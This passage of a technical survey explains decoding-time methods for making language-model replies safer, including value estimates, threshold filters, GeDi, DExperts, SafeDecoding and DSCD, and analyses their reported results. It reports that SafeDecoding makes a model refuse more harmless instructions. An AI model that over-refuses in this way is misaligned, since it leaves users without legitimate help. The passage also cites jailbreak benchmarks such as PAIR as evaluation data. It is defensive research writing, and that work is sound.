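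The difference is mostly in the training labels. To train a classifier for V, Yang and Klein give every prefix of a finished text the label of the whole text. A 50-token reply that begins with "Sure" and ends with break-in instructions therefore supplies 50 unsafe examples, the first of which is just "Sure". Other replies supply "Sure" with a safe label, so the classifier learns how often that opening leads to a safe reply.

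In FUDGE this led to a form of planning. When Yang and Klein steered GPT-2 towards the topic of space, it wrote about a "mysterious ship". "Ship" was not on their list of space words, but it led easily to "Earth", which was. In one couplet, the model had to rhyme with "fear" on the tenth syllable. It could have written "clear" after seven syllables, but it wrote "pretty" first, which made "clear" the tenth.

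### Four rules compared

The table shows four rules for using V, applied to the question about the door. The "safe" column gives the chance of a safe reply if the software changes only this token and the base model writes the rest.

| Rule | Sure | Sorry | Why | Safe | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.47 | 0 |
| Bayes | 0.26 | 0.57 | 0.17 | 0.70 | 0.25 |
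| Exponential tilt, strength 2 | 0.28 | 0.57 | 0.15 | 0.69 | 0.21 |
| Threshold of 0.5 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| ARGS, weight 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.90 | 1.20 |

The Bayes rule reproduces the base model's safe replies. It leaves "Sure" with a probability of 0.26 because a fifth of the replies that begin with "Sure" are safe, and later steps must steer away from the unsafe ones.

The exponential tilt, also called the Gibbs rule, multiplies each base probability by $e^{\lambda V}$ and rescales. It maximises the average V of the next token minus $1/\lambda$ times the KL divergence, so a larger strength $\lambda$ increases predicted safety but changes the base probabilities more. The Bayes rule is the same tilt with $\log V$ in place of V and a strength of 1. The two rules nearly agree in the table but differ for a token certain to lead to harm. The Bayes rule gives such a token a probability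 of 0. At a strength of 2, the exponential tilt divides its odds relative to a perfectly safe token by only $e^2$, or about 7.4.

The threshold rule removes every token with a V below 0.5 and rescales the probabilities of the rest. As with a word ban, this is the smallest change that rules those tokens out. "Sorry" remains three times as likely as "Why", as in the base model, even though their V values differ slightly.

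ARGS was proposed to guide decoding with a reward model, which scores text by how much people would like it. Einbinder and colleagues describe its rule as adding a weighted V to each token's probability and choosing the token with the highest total. With a weight of 1, the totals are 0.8 for "Sure", 1.2 for "Sorry" and 0.9 for "Why", so the rule always picks "Sorry" and keeps none of the base model's variety.

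*Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) describes ARGS as adding the weighted reward to the raw logit rather than to the probability. The two versions can rank tokens differently at the same weight. In the example, "Sorry" overtakes "Sure" at a weight of 0.43 when V is added to probabilities, but only at 0.99 when it is added to logits. A weight that works in one implementation may therefore have almost no effect in the other.

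### Gradients and reward models

PPLM uses a classifier attached to the base model's hidden states. It calculates the gradient, which shows how small changes to those states would raise the classifier's score, then moves the states in that direction and computes new token probabilities from them. *Plug and Play Counterfactual Text Generation for Model Robustness* (2022) reports that this takes about ten moves. *Plug and Play Language Models* (2019), which introduced PPLM, starts from the same use of Bayes' rule as FUDGE, but Yang and Klein point out that PPLM optimises the score of the text with one more token added, not the score of the finished text.

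A reward model can guide decoding without gradients. Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024) report that their method, ARGS, raised the average reward by 19.56% over greedy decoding. GPT-4 rated the ARGS reply at least as good as the greedy one in 64.33% of comparisons. Both figures concern human preferences in general, so they do not show how much harm the method prevents. A reward model trained only on finished replies may also be unreliable when scoring the first few words of a reply.

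*Reward-Augmented Decoding* (2023), or RAD, trains a reward model to predict the finished text's score from every partial text. It then raises the probabilities of the candidate tokens with the best predicted scores. DExperts and GeDi instead get their signal by comparing the probabilities of differently trained language models. RAD's reward model, built on the smallest GPT-2, processes text in one direction only, so adding a token does not change what it has already computed for earlier ones. The software saves computation by storing those results and processing only the new token.

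### A linear boundary inside the model

Ko, Chen and colleagues (2025) did not use a separate reward model in *Large Language Models Can Become Strong Self-Detoxifiers*. They ran about 2 million human-labelled comments through the base model and recorded the hidden state at the end of each one. They then used a formula, rather than a training run, to calculate the linear boundary that best separates toxic comments from non-toxic ones.

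Their method, SASA, adds each candidate token to the text and measures the margin, which is how far the resulting hidden state lies from the boundary, and on which side. SASA converts the margins of all candidates into numbers that add up to 1, multiplies them by a strength $\beta$ and adds them to the logits. This is an exponential tilt with a margin in place of V. In one example, an angry message ends with "I wish you", and SASA cuts the probability of "die" from 0.03 under ordinary sampling to 0.003.

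The margin describes the text so far plus one token. It can catch "die" because adding that word already makes the text toxic, but it would probably be less useful for "Sure".

The table gives average maximum toxicity for Llama-2-7b, a 2023 model without chat training, with both methods at a strength of 500. Ko and colleagues took the highest toxicity score among 25 continuations of each prompt and averaged these over the prompts.

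| Prompts | No intervention | RAD | SASA |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealToxicityPrompts, non-toxic | 0.323 | 0.143 | 0.101 |
| RealToxicityPrompts, most challenging | 0.870 | 0.481 | 0.426 |
| AttaQ | 0.468 | 0.264 | 0.142 |

The two methods scale their scores differently, so comparing them at similar perplexity is fairer than comparing them at equal strength. On the challenging prompts, SASA at its strongest still does better, with a perplexity of 7.20 against 7.33 for RAD. On the non-toxic prompts, RAD does better, reaching a toxicity of 0.143 at a perplexity of 6.41, while SASA reaches 0.146 only at 7.34.

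SASA did best on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat-trained model. Toxicity on the challenging prompts fell from 0.727 to 0.234, and the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation fell from 89% to 17%. At a perplexity of about 7.4, toxicity was 0.283 with SASA and 0.408 with RAD. Ko and colleagues suggest that a model trained for safety represents toxicity more clearly in its hidden states. When they combined SASA with a list of 403 banned words on Llama-2-7b, toxicity on the challenging prompts fell from 0.426 to 0.178, but perplexity rose from 7.2 to 19.7.

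SASA may work less well at low temperatures. Saglam and Kalogerias (2026), in *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything*, reran Ko and colleagues' code on GPT-2 Large at a temperature of 0.1. SASA at a strength of 100 lowered average maximum toxicity only from 0.591 to 0.579, while RAD at the same strength lowered it to 0.134. Saglam and Kalogerias explain that one token has nearly all the probability at such temperatures, so SASA's adjustments have little effect. This can't be the whole explanation, because RAD uses the same formula and still worked. SASA's scores sum to 1 across all the candidates, which may make the differences between them too small.

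### Training a model to estimate V

In *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023) trained a separate scorer to estimate the expected final reward of a partial reply. If the reward is 1 for a safe reply and 0 for an unsafe one, this expected reward is V, the probability that the finished reply will be safe. They applied the exponential tilt and proved that it gives the best trade-off between expected reward and KL divergence at each token.

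They compared two ways of training the scorer. In the first, which follows FUDGE, the base model writes a complete reply, and the reply's final reward becomes the target for every position in it. If a reply that begins with "Sure" turns out unsafe, its target after "Sure" is 0, and the average target over many such openings approaches 0.2. The targets are unbiased only if the base model wrote the replies.

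The other way to train the scorer is to set each position's target from the scorer's own estimates for the next position. In the example, the target before the first token is the average of the scorer's current estimates for "Sure", "Sorry" and "Why", weighted by the base model's probabilities for those tokens. Only the last position uses the actual reward, and repeated training spreads that information back to earlier positions. With this method, the training replies can come from any source, although the base model must still supply the token probabilities.

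An operator can change the strength of the tilt or combine scorers for several goals without further training. Mudgal and colleagues report that their scorer worked on a base model it was not trained for. This would make Controlled Decoding easier to maintain, since V is in principle specific to one model. They also used the same scorer to choose between blocks of several tokens.

### Calculating the future with a simpler model

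*TRACE Back from the Future* (2025) replaces a trained scorer's guess about how a reply will end with a calculation on a hidden Markov model, a much simpler model that imitates the base model's text. A hidden Markov model moves between a fixed number of hidden states, and the current state alone determines the probabilities for the next token and the next state. TRACE can therefore add up the probabilities of all possible continuations by working backwards from the end, without generating any of them. It combines the result with a simple toxicity classifier to get the expected toxicity after each candidate token.

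The weakness of a hidden Markov model is that it retains little information about the preceding text. Yidou-Weng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Tractable Distributions of Language Model Continuations*, give the example "they fired the coach after just one". Replacing "coach" with "employee" should make "season" less likely as the next word, but it barely changed the hidden Markov model's predictions. Their method, LTLA, sets the hidden Markov model's starting state using the base model's hidden state, which summarises the preceding text. The hidden Markov model then calculates the probabilities of what follows.

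With GPT-2 Large on RealToxicityPrompts, the probability of a toxic continuation fell from 0.254 to 0.016 with TRACE and to 0.015 with LTLA. Decoding took 14% longer with LTLA than without it. LTLA's better summary of the preceding text made almost no difference to toxicity, although it improved the simple model's predictions of the next few words.

Both results concern rude text. The calculation is exact only if the classifier is simple, and the one in TRACE treats a text's toxicity as a product of separate contributions from its tokens. Like a word list, such a classifier has difficulty detecting polite instructions for breaking into a house. The calculation is also exact only for the simple model, whose predictions can differ from the base model's.

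### Adjusting the prompt at test time

Saglam and Kalogerias do not estimate V. Their method, TIDE, changes the embeddings of the prompt's tokens and leaves the decoding procedure as it is. It generates a short continuation and has an outside tool score its toxicity. If the score is 0.5 or more, TIDE adds small random changes to the embeddings, generates and scores a continuation for each version, and uses the scores to estimate which direction lowers toxicity. It then moves the embeddings in that direction and tries again. In every case, the adjusted embeddings still corresponded to the original words.

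On GPT-2 Large, TIDE reduced the share of challenging prompts with a toxic continuation from 64% to 0.3%. This partly follows from the design, because TIDE kept running until the output passed the same toxicity scorer used in the evaluation. The researchers also tested with a different toxicity classifier and again found lower toxicity than with other methods at comparable perplexity. TIDE needs no training, but it took about 9 seconds per prompt, compared with about 1 second for RAD.

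### Value-filtered decoding

Most of these methods change the probabilities at every step, even when the reply is heading somewhere harmless. Einbinder and colleagues designed value-filtered decoding to leave such replies alone. It applies the threshold rule with an estimate of V from a small network, the value head, which takes the base model's hidden state as input. At each position, the software does the following:

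1. It draws one token from the base model's ordinary distribution and estimates V after that token.
2. If the estimate is at least the threshold $c$, it accepts the token and moves on.
3. If not, it draws 39 more candidates and accepts the first one that reaches the threshold.
4. If all 40 candidates fail, it falls back on the one with the highest estimate.

The software can draw tokens until one passes, instead of scoring the whole vocabulary. This gives exactly the distribution in the table, with 0.75 for "Sorry" and 0.25 for "Why". In that example, 60% of draws would produce "Sure" and fail, so the chance of 40 failures in a row is about one in a billion. But if tokens below the threshold had a combined probability of 99%, all 40 candidates would fail about two thirds of the time, and the software would have to accept a token it had rejected.

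Einbinder and colleagues prove that, if V is exact, the filter never makes a safe ending less likely. Suppose the reply has reached a point where V is at least $c$. V is the average of its values after each possible next token, and the filter removes only values below $c$, so it can't lower the average. Applying this argument backwards from the last token to the first gives the result for the whole reply.

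With an exact V and a prompt that starts above the threshold, the filter would let through only safe replies and never need the fallback, which is better than the theorem suggests. Once a reply is finished, V is either 1 or 0, so any threshold above 0 would block the final token of an unsafe reply. And if V is at least $c$ now, at least one possible next token must also have a V of at least $c$, because the current V is the average over the possible next tokens. Any unsafe replies that remain for such prompts come from errors in the estimate or from too few candidates.

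### The bound on needless interventions

Einbinder and colleagues prove that the share of safe replies in which the filter needlessly rejects a token is at most

$$\frac{c}{1-c} \times \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1-p}{p}\right]$$

where $p$ is the base model's chance of answering a given prompt safely, and the average is over prompts whose replies were safe. For a threshold of 0.2 and a $p$ of 0.9, the bound is 0.25 × 0.111, or about 2.8%.

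To see why, suppose that 900 of 1,000 replies are safe and 100 are unsafe. Among replies in which V falls below 0.2 at some point, fewer than 20% end safely, by the definition of V, so at least 80% are unsafe. Since only 100 replies are unsafe, at most 125 can fall below the threshold, and at most 25 of those are safe. So at most 2.8% of the 900 safe replies ever fall below it.

Einbinder and colleagues reach the same bound with a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value always equals its current value, like the money of a gambler who makes only fair bets. Their quantity is the current odds that the reply will be unsafe, divided by those odds at the start. It is a martingale among replies that end safely. Because it starts at 1 and is never negative, it has at most a 1 in $k$ chance of ever reaching $k$. In the example, the odds of an unsafe reply start at 1 to 9. When V falls to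 0.2, they are 4 to 1, which is 36 times as high. V therefore falls that low in at most 1 in 36 safe replies, or 2.8%. The bound holds for replies of any length.

The guarantee becomes weaker for riskier prompts. With the same threshold and a $p$ of 0.5, up to 25% of safe replies could be affected. With a $p$ of 0.1, the formula gives an upper limit above 100%, so there is no guarantee.

### Calibrating an estimated V

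The proof requires the exact V, which nobody has. A value head only estimates V, and one mistakenly low estimate among hundreds of tokens is enough to trigger an intervention. The estimates also may not form a martingale, so a threshold of 0.2 no longer guarantees the 2.8% bound.

Einbinder and colleagues therefore set the threshold from data. They take new replies from the base model, keep the safe ones and record the lowest estimate in each. They then choose the highest threshold that would trigger interventions in no more than a target share of these replies, with a small correction for sample size. With 860 safe replies and a target of 5%, at most 42 may have a lowest estimate below the threshold. This procedure, called conformal risk control, keeps the average rate of needless interventions at or below the target no matter how poor the value head is. But a poor value head makes the method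 less safe, because the threshold has to be lower to meet the target.

The guarantee assumes that future prompts and replies resemble the calibration data. For example, an operator who calibrates on general questions and then opens the service to children would need to calibrate again.

### What the filter achieved

Einbinder and colleagues tested the filter with small open models, including Mistral-7B-Instruct, on three public safety datasets. They trained the value head on 5,000 prompts with 16 or 24 replies each. The table shows the filter's target rate of needless interventions and the share of replies that a judge model rated harmless.

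| Dataset | Base model | Controlled Decoding | Value-filtered decoding | Target rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 0.84 | 0.905 | 0.935 | 45% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.76 | 0.795 | 0.935 | 85% |
| BeaverTails | 0.86 | 0.885 | 0.925 | 65% |

The filter made replies safer on all three datasets, but the comparison with Controlled Decoding is less clear than it looks. The figures come from an experiment on errors in V that ran Controlled Decoding at a strength of 0.2, the weakest the researchers tried. In the example with the door, that strength would lower the probability of "Sure" only from 0.60 to 0.57. The standard errors are about 0.02 to 0.03, so only the gap on PKU-SafeRLHF is clearly larger than chance would explain. When the researchers varied the strength of every method, the filter's trade-off between safety and helpfulness was similar to the others', and on PKU-SafeRLHF it had no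 advantage, though its replies were consistently closer to the base model's.

The target rates in the table are far from the 2.8% of the worked example. Results on HH-RLHF at other settings show why the researchers needed such high rates:

| Target rate of needless interventions | Replies left unchanged | Rated harmless | Replies that used the fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 83% | 0.830 | 0.5% |
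| 25% | 64% | 0.895 | 1.5% |
| 45% | 44% | 0.935 | 4.5% |
| 65% | 31% | 0.960 | 9.5% |
| 85% | 13% | 0.960 | 68% |

At a target of 5%, the filter did not measurably improve on the base model's 0.84. Safety improved only when the operator accepted changes to a quarter or more of the safe replies. With an exact V, even a low threshold would stop every unsafe reply, so the shortfall comes mostly from errors in the value head. The head's average score over the first quarter of a reply identified 70% of the unsafe replies on HH-RLHF and 53% on BeaverTails.

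The filter made some replies worse. When a user asked about Molotov cocktails, the base model declined and suggested reading about their history. The filter rejected a token partway through the refusal, and the new continuation began to describe what the device consists of. Rejecting a token changes the rest of the reply, and the value head can also mispredict the safety of the new continuation.

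The threshold makes the filter less sensitive to some errors. In the example, an error of 0.1 in every value would not change the filter's output, because none of the values is near 0.5. The same errors could shift up to about 10% of the probability under a tilt of strength 2. If many tokens have values close to the threshold, the filter can be more sensitive to errors than the tilt. In the experiment, the researchers added random noise to the estimates, and the filter scored higher on harmlessness than the tilt in 14 of 15 comparisons, including those without noise.

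All of these safety ratings are weakened by the use of one model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, both to label the value head's training data and to judge the results. If it labels a certain kind of harmful reply as safe, the value head learns to allow such replies and the judge counts them as successes. Einbinder and colleagues checked 280 of its safety labels by hand and agreed with 91.4%, after adjusting its instructions to improve agreement. The problem could distort the absolute gains more than the comparison with Controlled Decoding, because both methods used the same value head. A different judge or human raters would give a better test of the absolute gains.

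## Steering away from what an unsafe model would say

Some methods compare two predictions of the next token, one from a model that tends to write harmful text and one from a model that does not. If the harmful model gives a token a much higher probability than the safe one, the method lowers that token's probability. These methods do not need a classifier or an estimate of how the reply will end. The harmful prediction can come from a separately trained model, from the base model with a prompt that asks for toxic text, or from one of the base model's layers.

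### Comparing two predictions

Suppose the reply so far reads "You are", as in the earlier example. One small model has learned from polite comments and another from toxic ones, and they predict the next token as follows:

| Next token | Base model | Polite model | Toxic model | Polite ÷ toxic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| learning | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.24 | 2.5 |
| close | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 2.5 |
| stupid | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.60 | 0.1 |
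| purple | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 1 |

By Bayes' rule, the ratio in the last column is the factor by which a token changes the odds that the text is polite rather than toxic. If the odds are even after "You are", adding "stupid" makes them 1 to 10. Unlike a fixed penalty for each word, the ratio depends on context. After "There are no", both models might give "stupid questions" a similarly high probability, so the ratio for "stupid" would be close to 1 and the software would barely change that word's probability.

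GeDi, which Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020) introduced in *GeDi*, uses the comparison as a classifier. It runs a class-conditional language model, which writes polite or toxic text depending on a label, once with each label. If both classes are equally common, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the text is polite:

$$P(\text{polite} \mid y_{1:t}) = \frac{P(y_{1:t} \mid \text{polite})}{P(y_{1:t} \mid \text{polite}) + P(y_{1:t} \mid \text{toxic})}$$

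Starting from even odds, this probability is 0.71 after "learning" and 0.09 after "stupid". GeDi raises it to a power $\omega$ and multiplies it by the base model's probability for the token. With $\omega = 1$, the probability of "stupid" falls from 14% to 2%. The recommended power is 30, which in this simplified calculation would practically eliminate "stupid" but also "purple", even though the polite and toxic models give "purple" the same probability.

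Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, skip the classification step and combine the logits of three models:

$$z' = z + \alpha\,(z^+ - z^-)$$

Here $z$ comes from the base model, $z^+$ from the polite model (the expert) and $z^-$ from the toxic model (the anti-expert). This is the same as multiplying each base probability by the ratio in the table, raised to the power $\alpha$, and rescaling. The probability of "stupid" falls to 0.7% at $\alpha = 1$ and to 0.03% at $\alpha = 2$, the value the researchers used against toxicity.

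The two methods differ most for tokens that the polite model strongly prefers. Suppose the polite model gives one token 20 times the probability that the unsafe model does, and another token 200 times. Starting from even odds, GeDi gives these tokens probabilities of 0.95 and 0.995 of being polite, so it treats them almost alike. DExperts, at $\alpha = 1$, boosts the second token ten times as much as the first. This could promote strange tokens, so DExperts first applies top-p filtering to the base model's distribution and adjusts only the tokens that remain.

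### What DExperts achieved on GPT-2

Liu and colleagues trained the anti-expert on about 160,000 comments that at least half of the annotators had marked as toxic, and the expert on 1.4 million comments that no annotator had marked as toxic. They steered GPT-2 Large on 10,000 non-toxic openings (1,000 for PPLM, because it was slow) and drew 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each opening.

| Method | Openings with a toxic continuation | Seconds per continuation |
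|---|---|---|
| None | 52.0% | 0.094 |
| PPLM | 51.8% | 25.39 |
| Further training on non-toxic text | 36.0% | 0.094 |
| GeDi | 21.7% | 0.276 |
| DExperts, anti-expert only | 19.1% | 0.248 |
| DExperts, small expert and anti-expert | 11.8% | 0.186 |
| DExperts, large expert and anti-expert | 12.8% | 0.334 |

Text generated by the polite expert alone scored 46.4%, little better than the base model's. Most of the benefit therefore came from the comparison with the toxic model. Small models worked as well as large ones, which suggests that a model can detect an insult without being good enough to write the whole reply.

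With only an anti-expert, the base model replaces the expert, and the formula becomes $(1+\alpha)z - \alpha z^-$. This still reduced toxicity, but the continuations were less fluent and more repetitive. The anti-expert has learned the general style of internet comments as well as toxicity, so subtracting its logits penalises both. Adding the logits of an expert trained on polite comments from the same source cancels much of the penalty on style.

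Liu and colleagues asked three crowdworkers to judge each of 960 pairs of continuations, drawn from 120 openings. They rated DExperts less toxic more often than each of the four alternatives: unmodified GPT-2, PPLM, further training and GeDi. Against unmodified GPT-2, the crowdworkers chose DExperts as less toxic 10% more often than the reverse and rated the two equally fluent.

If all openings were equally risky, the fall from 52.0% to 12.8% would correspond to a fall from about 3% to 0.5% of individual continuations. In most of the pairs that people compared, neither text would then have been toxic enough for the automatic measure to count, which could explain why the difference looks small by comparison.

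Automatic scores may also overstate how well these methods work. In *Self-Detoxifying Language Models via Toxification Reversal*, Leong, Cheng and colleagues (2023) checked outputs manually and found that their toxicity classifier was more likely to mistake toxic text for non-toxic when it came from DExperts or GeDi. They suggest that the models used for steering had learned patterns similar to those the classifier relied on. Their method instead changes the base model's attention layers. It scored worse than DExperts on the classifier, but human raters judged its text less toxic in 18.8% of comparisons and DExperts' text less toxic in 9.4%, with ties in the rest. That comparison used only 50 samples, and agreement between raters was only fair.

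### Prompting the model to be toxic

Self-debiasing, which Schick and colleagues proposed in 2021, needs no second model. The software runs the base model once on the ordinary text and once with a prefix such as "The following text is harmful:" in front of it. It then calculates the difference $\Delta$ between the token's ordinary probability and its probability after the prefix:

$$P'(y_t) \propto \begin{cases} P(y_t) & \text{if } \Delta \ge 0 \\ P(y_t)\,e^{\lambda\Delta} & \text{if } \Delta < 0 \end{cases}$$

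The method therefore penalises only tokens that the prefix makes more likely. If the prefix led the model to make the same predictions as the toxic model in the example, $\Delta$ for "stupid" would be 0.14 − 0.60 = −0.46. With $\lambda = 10$, the probability of "stupid" would fall from 14% to about 0.2%.

Because the formula uses a difference and not a ratio, it has little effect on rare tokens. If the prefix raises a slur's probability from 0.001 to 0.02, the slur becomes 20 times as likely, but $\Delta$ is only −0.019. With $\lambda = 10$, the penalty is then just 17%. A toxic prefix may spread probability over many different insults, each of them rare, and this could explain why self-debiasing needed a large $\lambda$ in Leong and colleagues' tests on GPT-2 Large:

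| Method | Non-toxic openings | Toxic openings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.2% | 84.2% |
| Self-debiasing, λ = 10 | 32.3% | 80.6% |
| Self-debiasing, λ = 100 | 20.3% | 65.5% |
| GeDi | 24.8% | 34.2% |
| DExperts | 10.0% | 42.2% |

The figures are again the share of openings for which at least one of 25 continuations was toxic. GeDi did better than DExperts on toxic openings and worse on non-toxic ones. Self-debiasing at its strongest did slightly better than GeDi on non-toxic openings but had much less effect on toxic ones. A toxic opening may already make insults likely in the base model's predictions, in which case the prefix would change them less.

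### Adjusting only the first tokens

For dangerous requests, whether the model refuses often depends on the first few tokens of its reply. Once a reply has begun "Sure, first", even a safety-trained model may continue with instructions. Its next-token predictions then resemble the unsafe model's, so comparing the two gives little sign that the reply is harmful.

SafeDecoding, published in 2024, therefore intervenes only at the start. Its developers fine-tune a copy of the chat model to refuse harmful requests. For the first few tokens, the software considers only candidates that both models rank highly and combines their probabilities:

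$$P' = P_{\text{base}} + \alpha\,(P_{\text{tuned}} - P_{\text{base}})$$

The base model then writes the rest by itself. In the earlier example about a neighbour's locked door, the base model gave "Sure" a probability of 0.6. Suppose the tuned copy gives it 0.1. At a strength of 1, the result is the tuned copy's 0.1. At a strength of 2, the formula gives 0.6 − 1.0 = −0.4, so the software effectively rules out "Sure". When the two models agree, as they should on harmless questions, the probabilities stay the same.

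The tuned copy may also refuse harmless requests. In *DSCD*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested SafeDecoding on Llama-2-7b-chat, a 2023 chat model. SafeDecoding lowered the attack success rate from 18% to 4% against PAIR, a method for writing jailbreaks automatically. It also lowered the same measure from 94% to 78% on AlpacaEval, a set of ordinary, harmless instructions, probably because the model refused more of them.

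### Comparing a model's own layers

DSCD, short for Detoxification with Self-Constrained Decoding, takes both predictions from inside the base model. A language model processes text through a stack of layers and normally predicts the next token only after the last one. DSCD also applies the final prediction step to earlier layers, a technique called early exit, and compares the results:

1. It finds the "toxic layer", where the hidden states for a safe and an unsafe reply differ most.
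2. It finds the "safety layer", whose predictions for the next token differ most from those of the toxic layer.
3. It finds the "hallucination layer", whose predictions differ most from those of the final layer.
4. It adds the toxic and hallucination layers' probabilities and subtracts the safety layer's, which gives an estimate of the unsafe prediction, $q_B$.
5. It divides the final layer's probability for each plausible token by $q_B$ and rescales.

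The labels describe how the method uses the layers and do not show that toxicity is stored in a particular place. The formula for $q_B$ can also give a negative number, so an implementation needs an extra rule for that case.

DSCD has two modes. The dynamic mode finds the toxic layer separately for each prompt, which requires both a safe and an unsafe reply to that prompt. The fixed mode uses a layer chosen in advance, such as layer 28 in Llama-2-7b-chat, so it is the practical choice for a live service.

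The table shows the average percentage of safe replies on SafeEdit, a set of jailbreak tests. RoBERTa is a small language model that the researchers used as a safety classifier, and GPT-4o is a much larger chat model.

| Model and judge | No intervention | DSCD, dynamic | DSCD, fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat, RoBERTa | 57.5 | 65.9 | 62.1 |
| Llama-2-7b-chat, GPT-4o | 42.9 | 45.7 | 44.5 |
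| Qwen2-7B-Instruct, RoBERTa | 42.1 | 57.9 | 56.3 |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct, GPT-4o | 36.7 | 41.6 | 42.0 |

The gains are much smaller with GPT-4o as the judge. Dong and colleagues say that RoBERTa only detects certain tokens and does not assess the reply's meaning, so the GPT-4o results deserve more weight. The GPT-4o percentages correspond to only 35 or 49 replies per test, so gains of 2 to 5 points could be due to chance. On DangerousQA, another set of dangerous questions, GPT-4o judged two of the four models less safe with DSCD than without it.

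On SafeEdit, DSCD lowered a fluency score based on short word sequences by 4% to 16%, depending on the model and mode. Dong and colleagues nevertheless describe its fluency as comparable to the base model's. The score barely changed on the PAIR jailbreaks, where DSCD cut the attack success rate from 18% to 10%. DSCD also refused fewer ordinary instructions than SafeDecoding, since the corresponding figure on AlpacaEval fell only from 94% to 92%.

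The running times are hard to interpret. Dong and colleagues put the extra time at about 2.17%, but their measurements for the fixed mode range from 14% faster to 16% slower than the base model. With an uncensored version of Llama 2, DSCD was 14% faster in one comparison and 6% slower in another. Differences in reply length may explain some of this, because a shorter reply can take less time even if each token takes longer.

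### A strong subtraction that ruined good replies

Hu and colleagues, most of them at Alibaba's Qwen team, ran a pilot study in 2025 that shows how costly such a comparison can be. They used contrastive decoding, which subtracts one model's logits from another's:

$$z' = z - \alpha z^-$$

The base model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The subtracted logits came from an uncensored copy with a system prompt telling it to be disrespectful and to answer every question regardless of morality or law. The questions came from BeaverTails.

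Raising $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 cut the share of harmful replies from 12.28% to 6.55%. For questions that the base model had already answered safely, the quality score fell from 64.5 to nearly 0. This score is the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4o, acting as judge, preferred the reply to its own.

One likely cause follows from the formula. On a harmless question, the two models should mostly agree. If they agree exactly, $z^- = z$ and the result is

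$$z' = (1 - \alpha)\,z$$

Multiplying all logits by $1 - \alpha$ has the same effect as a temperature of $1/(1-\alpha)$. At $\alpha = 0.5$, the temperature is 2, which raises the probability of "stupid" from 14% to 21% in the "You are" example. At $\alpha = 0.75$, the temperature is 4. At $\alpha = 1$, every logit is 0, so every token in the vocabulary is equally likely and the reply is nonsense.

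DExperts avoids this problem. If the expert and anti-expert agree, their logits cancel and leave the base model unchanged. The version with only an anti-expert also leaves the base model unchanged when the two agree, because $(1+\alpha)z - \alpha z = z$. The weights on the logits add up to 1 in both formulas but to $1 - \alpha$ in plain subtraction, so a stronger intervention there also makes the base model's own preferences count for less.

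Real models agree only approximately, and small disagreements can then decide the outcome. Suppose the base model and the uncensored copy both give a sensible token a probability of 0.9, but an absurd token has a probability of one in a billion in the base model and one in a trillion in the copy. At full strength, the absurd token becomes 1,000 times as likely as the sensible one.

The missing weight is probably not the only cause of the damage. The uncensored copy also tries to answer the question, so subtracting its logits may penalise useful answers along with harmful ones. Rerunning the pilot with $(1+\alpha)z - \alpha z^-$ would show how much of the damage came from the missing weight.

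The poor quality of the replies may also explain part of the drop in harmful ones. The classifier is instructed to ignore vague or very short examples of harm, so it should usually label incoherent replies harmless. It still flagged 6.55% of replies at full strength, so either some were coherent enough to be harmful or it wrongly flagged garbled text.

### The plausibility cut-off

When Li and colleagues introduced contrastive decoding in 2022, they wanted better writing, not safety, and subtracted a small model's predictions from a large model's. They also restricted the choice to tokens that the large model considered plausible. A token had to satisfy

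$$P(y_t) \ge \beta \max_w P(w)$$

where $\beta$ is a fraction that the operator sets. DSCD uses the same rule with a $\beta$ of 0.1.

In the "You are" example, the most likely token has a probability of 0.61, so the minimum is 0.061. The table shows what happens when the software subtracts the toxic model's logits from the base model's at full strength.

| Method | learning | close | stupid | purple |
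|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.61 | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| Full subtraction | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| Full subtraction with cut-off | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0 |

Subtraction makes "stupid" less likely but raises "purple" from 3% to 14%, because the toxic model also assigns "purple" a low probability. The cut-off prevents this by removing "purple" before the subtraction.

The pilot appears to have had no such cut-off. Hu and colleagues describe subtracting the logits and then sampling with a top-k of 20, a top-p of 0.8 and a temperature of 0.7. Those filters cannot replace the cut-off because they rank tokens by the distorted scores. In the example, a top-k of 3 would remove "purple" if applied before subtraction, but applied afterwards it would keep "purple" and remove "stupid".

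The cut-off prevents absurd tokens but does not solve the problem that arises when the two models agree. If they agreed exactly in the example, full subtraction with the cut-off would give "learning", "close" and "stupid" a probability of one third each, making "stupid" more than twice as likely as in the base model.

An experiment on GPT-2 Large suggests that a cut-off can make a very strong intervention usable. In *Leashing the Inner Demons*, Xu, He and colleagues (2022) kept the base model's ten most likely tokens, then chose among them using only a toxic model's probabilities, favouring the tokens it rated least likely. This goes further than full subtraction because it ignores the base model's probabilities for those ten tokens. On toxic openings, the average toxicity score fell from 49.2 to 26.1 out of 100, while the diversity score rose from 61.7 to 80.6. Choosing less likely tokens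 would increase diversity anyway, so the rise does not show that the text read well.

### What the comparison requires

Most of these methods require every model to use the same vocabulary because they compare logits token by token. That comparison is meaningless if one model treats "stupid" as a single token and another splits it into "stup" and "id". The models can differ in size, so a developer can steer a large model with small ones from the same family, but may have to train new small models to steer one with a different vocabulary.

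Steering also requires access to the base model's probabilities. Liu and colleagues steered a small version of GPT-3 through OpenAI's service, which at the time returned log probabilities for the 100 most likely tokens. The share of openings with a toxic continuation fell from 51.5% to 11.1%. The same experiment would be harder on OpenAI's current models, which return at most 20 log probabilities per position, or none.

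The extra predictions also take time. DExperts and GeDi each add two model runs per token, and DExperts took two to three and a half times as long as GPT-2 alone. Self-debiasing adds one run for each toxic prefix but needs no memory for another model. SafeDecoding limits the extra computation to the first few tokens, though it still must store the parameters learned in tuning.

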